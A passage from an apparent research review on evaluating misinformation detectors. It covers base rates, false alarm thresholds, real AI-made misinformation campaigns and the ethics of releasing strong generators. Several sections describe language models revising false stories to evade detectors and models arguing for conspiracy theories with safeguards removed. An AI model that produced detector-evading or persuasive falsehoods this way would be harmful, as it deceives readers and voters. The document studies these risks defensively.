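share of flags that are correct = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

This is the same quantity as precision, with the base rate made explicit. The table gives it for a recall of 90 percent.

| Base rate | Correct flags, 5% false alarm rate | Correct flags, 0.5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
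| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

The first row shows the usual test, where the two detectors look almost equally good. When false articles are rare, the false alarm rate matters much more than recall. At a base rate of 1 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, perfect recall would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 15 to 17 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent would raise that share to 55 percent, even if recall dropped to 60 percent.

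Of the six detectors in the DriftBench comparison, CMIE had the lowest false alarm rate on unaltered news. If 1 percent of the items it checked were misinformation, about 12 percent of its flags would be correct.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A platform that automatically removed every flagged article would remove about seven true articles for each false one. A fact-checking team could still find the same detector useful, because about one in eight flagged articles would be false, compared with one in a hundred articles overall.

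### Recall at a fixed false alarm rate

This problem does not show up in the detector's accuracy. At a base rate of 1 percent, the detector with a 5 percent false alarm rate is right about 95 percent of the time, while a program that never flags an article is right 99 percent of the time.

Accuracy on a balanced test is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use. Suppose detector A has a recall of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, and detector B has a recall of 80.5 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent. Both are 90 percent accurate when half the articles are false. If only 1 percent were false, 8 percent of A's flags would be correct, compared with 62 percent of B's.

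It is more informative to choose a tolerable false alarm rate, set each detector's threshold to meet it, and then compare recall. This also makes the comparison fairer, since a suspicion score of 0.7 may mean quite different things for different detectors.

Measuring a low false alarm rate requires many true articles. If a detector raises no false alarms on 100 true articles, the 95 percent confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends up to about 3.6 percent. Lowering that upper limit to 0.5 percent requires about 740 true articles with no false alarms.

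ROC-AUC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. In *Beyond Easy Wins*, Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025) propose a different metric for authorship detectors, where a false alarm can mean accusing a student of cheating. Their weighted ROC-AUC averages recall over all false alarm rates, but the weight halves with every five-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate. They multiply this average by a stability factor, which halves for every ten points of standard deviation in the false alarm rate across writing styles and other conditions.

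The table shows the effect on two detectors, with machine-written texts from Mistral 7B, a small open model.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | Weighted ROC-AUC | Stability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 90.6 | 59.4 | 46.2 | 27.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 89.2 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 38.6 |

Binoculars is slightly ahead on ordinary ROC-AUC but well behind on the combined score. When the team altered some of the words in the machine-written texts, the average combined scores of the six detectors that need no training fell by 27 to 99 percent.

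The combined score improves on ROC-AUC, but it has two weaknesses. Only about 7 percent of the weight falls on false alarm rates below 0.5 percent, the range that matters most when the base rate is low. The stability factor also uses the best threshold for each condition separately, so a detector that separated the two classes perfectly in every condition, but needed a different threshold for each writing style, would get the maximum stability score. That detector could fail badly in use, where it would have only one threshold.

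### Evidence from authorship detectors

The most detailed evidence on low false alarm rates comes from authorship detectors, but veracity detectors have the same difficulty with thresholds.

Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, tested five detectors on news-like posts of about 500 characters. They set each detector's threshold to give a false alarm rate as close as possible to 5 percent on human-written CNN text, then ran the detectors on human-written BBC text.

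| Detector | False alarm rate, CNN | False alarm rate, BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Electra, trained on text from one model | 4% | 32% |
| Electra, trained on text from three models | 6% | 40% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector for GPT-2 | 19% | 24% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 5% | 5% |
| GPTZero | 7% | 10% |

The detector with a 40 percent false alarm rate on BBC text had looked like the best of the five. It caught 95 percent of the posts by the hardest generator, and at least 84 percent under each of six attempts at evasion. If 1 percent of posts were machine-written and the detector caught 84 percent of them, about 12 percent of its flags would be correct on CNN text and 2 percent on BBC text. The two outlets publish similar material, and Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues think the main difference is probably American versus British English.

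These results are now mostly of historical interest because the generators were small models from 2024 and earlier. They also overstate how often GPTZero, a commercial product, gave false alarms at its default threshold. The researchers loosened that threshold to make the comparison fair, but the default gave a false alarm rate below 0.3 percent on both outlets.

A year later, commercial detectors performed much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, such as news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels. They had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each passage. The next table uses a threshold of 0.5 for every detector. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 1 percent of passages are machine-written.

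| Detector | False alarm rate | Machine-written text missed, by model | Correct flags at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3–2.7% | 100% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% | 85–90% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% | 58–59% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 1% |

OriginalityAI missed over a third of the text by Claude Opus 4, but its flags would be more likely to be correct than GPTZero's. Pangram's figure of 100 percent is uncertain. The detector raised no false alarms among 1,992 passages, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends to about 0.19 percent. At that rate, about 84 percent of its flags would be correct.

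Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions set a "policy cap", the highest error rate they will tolerate, before choosing a detector. A university worried about false accusations might cap false alarms at 0.5 percent, then pick the detector that misses the least machine-written text under that cap. An institution more worried about missed text could cap misses instead. Of the detectors they compared, only Pangram met a 0.5 percent cap on false alarms without losing accuracy.

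They also tried a cap of 0.01 percent, and Pangram still missed only about 1 percent of the text from most models. Their sample is too small to confirm that a detector meets such a cap, since a single false alarm among 1,992 passages is already 0.05 percent. They also adjusted the thresholds on the same passages they used for scoring. The BBC experiment shows why a buyer should check the cap on new text of the kind the detector will be used on.

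The cost of catching a machine-written passage also depends on the base rate. Jabarian and Imas divide the price of a check by the detector's recall and get an average of $0.0228 per passage caught for Pangram. That figure is correct only if every passage submitted is machine-written. If 1 percent are, the cost per passage caught is about $2.28.

More recently, Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human-written passages by 99 authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. OriginalityAI flagged 19, or 3.8 percent, which is about 35 times its rate in the 2025 study, and 16 of the 19 were fiction. The texts differed between the two studies, and the detector's version and default threshold may have too, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the increase. Still, a buyer who relied on the earlier figure would have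 greatly underestimated how often OriginalityAI flagged these passages.

The Epoch AI test also shows that recall depends heavily on what the generator is asked to do. When models wrote from a short, basic prompt, the three detectors missed at most 1 percent of passages. When the same models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10 to 18 percent overall and 24 to 29 percent in scientific writing. Text adapted specifically to evade Pangram, as in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, got past it far more often. "Near zero on both errors" therefore fairly describes Pangram's results on ordinary machine-written text, but not on text meant to evade it.

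Social media posts are often short, so a detector's error rate on short passages matters. In a 2025 study, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human-written news and blog passages under 50 words, but it flagged 1.9 percent of Amazon reviews and 2.5 percent of restaurant reviews of that length. These rates come from only 160 passages in total. With a 2.5 percent false alarm rate, fewer than a third of Pangram's flags would be correct if 1 percent of the reviews were machine-written.

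Veracity detectors do far worse than this. In the NBC News experiment, GPT-4o with Google search had a ROC-AUC of 86.1 percent on the last round of false stories. If its suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 46 percent of false stories at a 5 percent false alarm rate and about 15 percent at a 0.5 percent rate. If 1 percent of stories were false, 8 percent of its flags would be correct at the higher false alarm rate and 23 percent at the lower one. Newer models may do better, but ROC-AUC alone doesn't show how many of a detector's flags would be correct or how many false stories it would miss.

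### What circulates outside the laboratory

A detector needs a low false alarm rate on the right sort of true articles, but it should also be tested on false articles that resemble the misinformation it will be used to detect.

*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, is one of the few studies of AI-made misinformation in circulation. It examines 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people across the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They include videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. Benchmarks typically use written news articles, whereas many of these items would need a transcript or a description before a text detector could process them.

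The researchers rated each item with a model of harm risk that the University of Westminster Press published in 2025.

| Rating | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a substantively false or misleading understanding | 94 | 83.9% |
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm | 46 | 41.1% |
| No potential for harm, or very little | 66 | 58.9% |

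The first two rows and the last two are separate ratings of the same 112 items. The possible harms range from financial scams and bad health advice to vigilante violence and mistrust of the police. Of the potential outcomes, 39 could affect all or much of society, ten could affect a particular community, eight could affect individuals of no particular group, and one could affect a specific person.

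The gap between 94 and 46 matters to evaluators because at least half of the substantively misleading items had little or no potential for harm. A detector could therefore have high recall on a collection like this and still miss many of the more harmful items. Reporting recall separately for those items would reveal this.

These figures can't be read as national proportions. Full Fact describes the collection as a snapshot of examples, not an exhaustive sample, so a confidence interval around 41.1 percent would mean little. The ratings also concern potential harm, which is easier to assess than actual harm. The study covers only AI-made items, and according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity fact-checks. That share isn't a base rate either, because fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful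 or important.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) uses a larger collection, comparing AI-generated posts with others among 91,452 misleading posts on X. The posts come from Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections, so the collection contains only what users noticed and flagged. An evaluator could still use such a collection to estimate which topics and kinds of falsehood are common, and then weight recall on a benchmark accordingly.

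### How many people it reaches

A false article can be convincing and still reach almost nobody. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that had both used ChatGPT alongside older methods.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which appeared to draw little attention, according to Antoniuk's (2026) article for the news site The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But much of the centre's output was original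 research by local employees, who apparently didn't know who they were working for. Passing that material would have been correct for an authorship detector, and might have been correct for a veracity detector.

OpenAI found that campaigns to place false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). An earlier OpenAI report describes another Russia-linked campaign that was elaborate but appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

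This evidence has gaps. OpenAI sees only what happens on its own service and the campaigns it catches, and it has an interest in how dangerous its product looks. Some of the successes come from operators' reports to their superiors, who presumably wanted good news. Even so, distribution seems to have mattered at least as much as the writing. A fake that deceives 40 percent of its 50 readers deceives 20 people, while one that deceives 10 percent of a newspaper's 50,000 readers deceives 5,000. Evasion rates and deception rates don't measure how many people read a fake, so neither can show how much damage a generator would do.

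### Are strong generators the wrong test?

If most misinformation in circulation is crude, a benchmark of polished machine-written articles could measure a problem that few people have. Full Fact's work gives this concern some support, since three quarters of what it checks is not AI-generated. According to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), an earlier Full Fact report warned that misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication. A newsroom choosing a detector for immediate use should care most about the detector's recall on the misinformation the newsroom currently receives.

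Crude misinformation can still be hard to detect. Putting a false caption on a genuine photograph takes no skill, but the photograph has no traces of manipulation and the caption may accurately describe a different event. In ManyFake, articles that put true claims in a mismatched context were among the hardest for Gemini 3 Flash to catch. If people misuse genuine material more often than they invent stories, a benchmark of wholly invented stories is too easy, however well the generator writes.

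The misinformation people observe is also a biased sample. Fact-checkers and platform users can only report the falsehoods they notice, and they are least likely to notice the best fakes. Nobody knows how much misinformation goes unnoticed, and it could be very little.

The mix of false articles can also change after a detector goes into use, because blocking the crude ones gives the people behind them a reason to try better methods. Suppose a detector catches 85 percent of common false articles and 50 percent of those from strong, adaptive generators. Its overall recall is about 83 percent if the strong generators write 5 percent of the false articles, and 67.5 percent if they write half. The objection is right in the first case, where the strong generators barely lower recall, but not in the second, where they lower it a great deal.

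Evaluators therefore have good reason to run both tests, but they should report the results separately. Testing on items like those in circulation estimates how the detector would perform now, while testing against strong generators estimates how far its performance could fall if attackers improved. Without an estimate of how common the strong fakes are, an average of the two results doesn't describe the detector's performance in either situation.

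### Stating the result

Suppose a team has finished an evaluation and wants to claim that its detector is robust. An overstated version might read:

> Our detector identifies AI-generated misinformation with 97 percent accuracy. It is robust to the latest language models and ready for use in newsrooms.

The 97 percent figure could be correct. A recall of 95 percent on the generators' first drafts and a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent on journalists' articles would produce it. But readers can't tell from the statement which models wrote the generated articles, whether those models had a chance to adapt, whether the articles were false, or how many flags would be correct at a realistic base rate.

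A better statement gives the attacker's budget, meaning how many tries the generator had and what it learned from the detector. It also includes machine-written true articles, as in the four-cell design. With invented figures, it might read:

> We tested one version of the detector on English news articles from three generators, A, B and C, none of which supplied training data. Each generator had up to ten tries at each of 400 stories and received only the detector's verdict. We kept the first version that the detector did not flag, or the last one if it flagged them all. Fact-checkers read all 1,200 articles and confirmed that 1,116 (93 percent) were false, and we excluded the rest. The false articles contained 890 different false claims. The detector flagged 60 percent of these articles (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 63), including 70 percent of those from generator A, 62 percent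 from B and 48 percent from C (43 to 53). Half of the set described invented events, and the other half were real stories with one altered detail. The detector flagged 74 percent of the first half and 46 percent of the second. We chose the threshold in advance, on separate articles, to keep false alarms near 0.5 percent. On 4,000 new true articles, the false alarm rate was 0.6 percent (0.4 to 0.9), with 0.4 percent for the half that journalists wrote and 0.8 percent for the half that language models wrote. If 1 percent of incoming articles were false and resembled those in this test, about half of the detector's flags would be correct. We also showed readers 200 of the false articles that the detector missed, mixed with 200 true ones. They judged 45 percent of the false articles (41 to 49) and 75 percent of the true ones to be true. These results support using the detector to choose articles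 for human review, but not to remove articles automatically. We did not test other languages, images, or attackers with more than ten tries.

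## Building and sharing strong generators for research

Anyone who can measure how well a generator deceives people can use that measurement to make it more deceptive. This is the main objection to scoring generators, and it also applies to building strong ones for tests and sharing their code or output.

### A measure of deception as a target

SALF, which improves a generator and a detector together, already targets evasion, which makes up half of the generator's reward. Feedback from a more capable detector can also improve a generator more. Chen and colleagues compared generators that received different explanations of why their false stories had failed. After six rounds, GPT-4o with the news archive detected the resulting stories with a ROC-AUC of 64.9 percent when the explanations came from a detector that could look up news, and 71.4 percent when they came from one that could not.

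Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, point out that malicious actors may give up on a technique if they can't tell whether it helps them. They could find out with a good measure of deceptiveness. Propagandists can already test stories by publishing them and counting readers, but this is slow.

The objection is more serious for automatic scoring programs than for experiments on readers. An attacker could run a scoring program on thousands of drafts, while a published experiment covers only a fixed set of articles. Current programs would not help much, because language models' credibility ratings correlate only weakly with people's. If researchers built a much better program, they would have good reason to keep it private.

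Developers can also use these measurements to make their models less deceptive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. When standard GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it was told to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points, and the model remained about as effective at reducing belief. The experiment showed that GPT-4o's built-in safeguards did little and that adding a simple instruction helped, neither of which a test of detectors could have shown.

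### The case for strong test generators

In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), Rowan Zellers, the Grover paper's first author, gave three reasons for releasing the model: it could do little damage, it was easy to copy, and defenders needed it.

The claim that Grover would do little damage rested on its weaknesses. Grover's own detector caught most of the articles it generated, and propagandists would have needed a lot of human labour to keep those articles on message. Current models write better and follow instructions more closely, so the argument no longer applies to new generators.

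The argument about copying has become stronger. The largest Grover cost about $35,000 to train, and Zellers expected serious adversaries to build something bigger, but now they can use a commercial model. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the conspiracy theory in 88 to 97 percent of the conversations in which they were told to. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21 percent, and left participants 14 points less convinced on average.

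The same work raises doubts about whether researchers need special generators at all. A version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points, which was not significantly more than the standard version's 11.9. The modified model added no clear danger, but it also added little to the test. (These were conversations, and the result might differ for news articles.)

Zellers and colleagues found direct evidence that access to generators helps authorship detectors. They trained detectors to recognise articles from the largest Grover when they had only a few examples of its output.

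| Training articles by machines | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 to 256 from the largest Grover | about 50% |
| The same, topped up to 5,000 with articles from the middle-sized Grover | about 78% |
| Nearly all 5,000 from the largest Grover | about 92% |

The weaker generator provided about two thirds of the possible gain over guessing. Researchers could therefore give defenders much of the benefit by releasing a weaker generator and a few articles from the strongest one. There is less evidence for veracity detectors. RADAR's detectors improved when trained against an adaptive generator, but its generators were small, publicly available models, so the result doesn't show that anyone needs to publish a stronger one.

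### The case against

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give a careful argument for caution. Computer security researchers often publish software flaws because the maker can usually fix them within weeks and send the fix to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse more often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice over the phone, which a software update can't fix. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

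Warning the public is one possible defence, but Shevlane and Dafoe worry that it could make people distrust true information. The evidence is mixed. The briefing on persuasion strategies that Guo and colleagues tested didn't change belief in true claims, but its benefit was small. Greene and Murphy (2023) found in *Debriefing works* that general warnings about misinformation had no consistent effect on people's ability to tell true stories from false ones.

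Publishing research makes the most difference to people who could apply it but could not have done it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Hardly anyone is still in this zone for ordinary false articles, since a chatbot will write them. Many people may still be in it for a system that revises articles against a particular detector, because running someone else's code is easier than designing such a system. Among defenders, publication is likely to help academics and small fact-checking organisations more than large technology companies, which could probably make the same discoveries without help.

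Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a fair reply to a team that is slightly ahead of its rivals, but it is less convincing when the capability is already sold commercially.

The case against sharing a generator is fairly weak if it is no better than public models, and much stronger if it is a working system tuned to evade a detector that people rely on.

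### Four release decisions

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 and released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Teams that have since built misinformation generators have made different choices.

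| Project | Public | Restricted | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | Code and smaller models | Largest model, at first only for approved researchers | Defenders need strong generators to study |
| SALF | Paper, with some of the prompts | Code and remaining prompts, for verified researchers on request | Preventing unmonitored misuse |
| Chen and colleagues | Code and data | Nothing | Preparing detectors for attacks |
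| ManyFake | Articles and prompts | No restriction stated | Exposing weaknesses speeds up safeguards |

The Grover team shared its largest model with more than 30 research teams that applied. In September 2019, the team dropped the application form because other large models were public by then and it saw little harm in a full release.

Tian and colleagues are the most cautious of the four, but they still publish an example of a rewritten story and explain what made it more credible. They also count SALF's technical complexity as a safeguard against misuse by non-experts, though that safeguard is weaker now that language models can write much of the software.

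Chen and colleagues repeat the Grover team's view that releasing generators is critical. But part of the original argument was that Grover was the best detector of its own writing, which doesn't apply to a veracity test whose generator is GPT-4o. They also say that detectors with high-quality retrieval can effectively counter their false stories. This is optimistic, because GPT-4o with Google search would miss many of the final stories at a tolerable false alarm rate. Their code works on news from other dates, so it could produce false versions of current stories, but it relies on a commercial model that attackers could use anyway.

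Wang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious actors could reuse ManyFake's articles or learn from its results which kinds of article evade detectors. They reply that defenders can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. This argument justifies publishing detectors' recall for each kind of falsehood, but it is a weaker reason for publishing all the articles.

### What happened after release

Outside researchers used Grover in their own studies. Schuster and colleagues, for instance, tested how well it could separate true text from false. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) extended the work to articles with images and captions, and *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (2023) studied the model itself. However, the 2020 paper cites a finding that models such as Grover and GPT-2 could not accurately detect fake reviews.

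No public report seems to link Grover to a real influence campaign. The operations researchers have documented, such as DC Weekly and the Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026, used OpenAI's models. The lack of reports is weak evidence that releasing Grover was harmless, because researchers can rarely tell from a published article which model wrote it. SALF and ManyFake are too recent for a lack of known misuse to mean much.

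### Safeguards and their costs

**Gated access** means researchers must apply for the material. Zellers said that checking every applicant was time-consuming, and objected that his team had made up the rules by itself. Ovadya and Whittlestone recommend funding shared vetting systems, so that each team doesn't have to look up applicants on Google. Gating slows replication and depends on someone continuing to answer requests. It may also favour researchers at well-known institutions.

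**Releasing scores instead of texts** lets others recalculate recall, confidence intervals and correlations, as long as each article is identified by an anonymous number. But they can't check the labels without the texts, so scores alone would not have revealed the mislabelled narratives in *Beyond Belief*.

Generating articles about **fictional or past events** makes them less useful to propagandists. A false story about an invented town can't mislead voters in a real one, but a detector with retrieval will find nothing about the town, so the test only measures how well the detector judges plausibility. Detectors can find evidence about past events, but newer models may have seen the true story in training. Some old falsehoods, such as those about vaccines, can still mislead people.

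Withholding the most deceptive articles from a public test set makes the test easier. Suppose a detector catches 600 of 1,000 false articles, and the researchers withhold the 100 most deceptive, of which it caught 20. Its recall rises from 60 percent on the full set to 64 percent on the public set (580 of 900). Researchers should report both figures and explain how they chose which articles to withhold. Otherwise later teams will compare their results on the easier set with the original 60 percent.

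**An outside audit** gives an independent team full access to check the labels and rerun the detectors. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest outside inspections of laboratories that handle dangerous microorganisms as a model. Everyone else has to trust the auditor, and somebody has to pay for the audit. In a related option, teams submit detectors as software, as they do at PAN, while the organisers keep the articles. The organisers can then run the same test on new detectors, although developers who can submit many versions may gradually tune them to the hidden articles.

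For most evaluations, a sensible compromise would be to publish an outline of the method, the scores for each article and a sample of articles about old events, and to share the rest only with auditors. Full publication is easier to defend when the generator is a public model with no special tuning.

### Experiments on people

Measuring deceptiveness requires showing people falsehoods, some of which they may believe. Warning them in advance makes their consent better informed but the results less realistic, because people who expect fakes read more suspiciously. Greene and Murphy got written consent without revealing that their study was about misinformation, then explained this afterwards and asked again for permission to use participants' data. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* describes an experiment with false medical claims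 in which participants could withdraw at any time and saw corrections immediately after answering.

The debriefing at the end of a study should leave participants no worse informed than they were before, but standard debriefings can fail to do this. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* that vaccine misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with harmless content. Among people who had a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. Standard debriefings worked better on non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

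Clayton and colleagues then tried a stronger version. Immediately after answering the main questions, participants read a detailed fact-check and ticked a box to confirm that they had seen false information for research purposes. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, the stronger version improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard version had no discernible effect. Some participants may just have given the answer the researchers clearly wanted. Clayton and colleagues say future work should test whether the change is sincere and lasts.

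Greene and Murphy provide some evidence that a specific correction can last. Participants read invented stories about COVID-19, then saw each one again with a statement that it was false and some accurate information. A week later, 1,547 of them rated the corrected stories 18.9 out of 100 for truthfulness, compared with 22.1 for false stories they hadn't seen before. But even after a second debriefing, 21.6 percent still believed a story linking a contact-tracing app to the firm Cambridge Analytica. For ethical reasons, the experiment had no group without a debriefing, and only 41 percent of the original participants completed the follow-up.

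Corrections also worked in the conspiracy experiments. After the modified GPT-4o had argued for a theory, participants had a second conversation in which its false claims were rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last. The first conversation had also increased trust in AI and belief in other conspiracy theories, and correcting specific claims might not undo those changes. To avoid spreading falsehoods further, the researchers had participants write mock social media posts instead of real ones.

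Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing a topic on which a leftover false belief would do little harm. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* used invented evidence that firefighters who take risks are better at their job. However, results on such topics may not carry over to politics or health, where beliefs are harder to correct.

Greene and Murphy cite a finding that fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers over six years reported a specific debriefing. For generated news articles, such a debriefing takes little extra work if fact-checkers marked the false claim in each article when they checked its validity. Researchers can then show each reader the false claims from the articles that reader saw, with a correction for each. This matters most for mixed-truth articles, because telling readers only that an article was "fake"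 could make them reject the accurate parts too.
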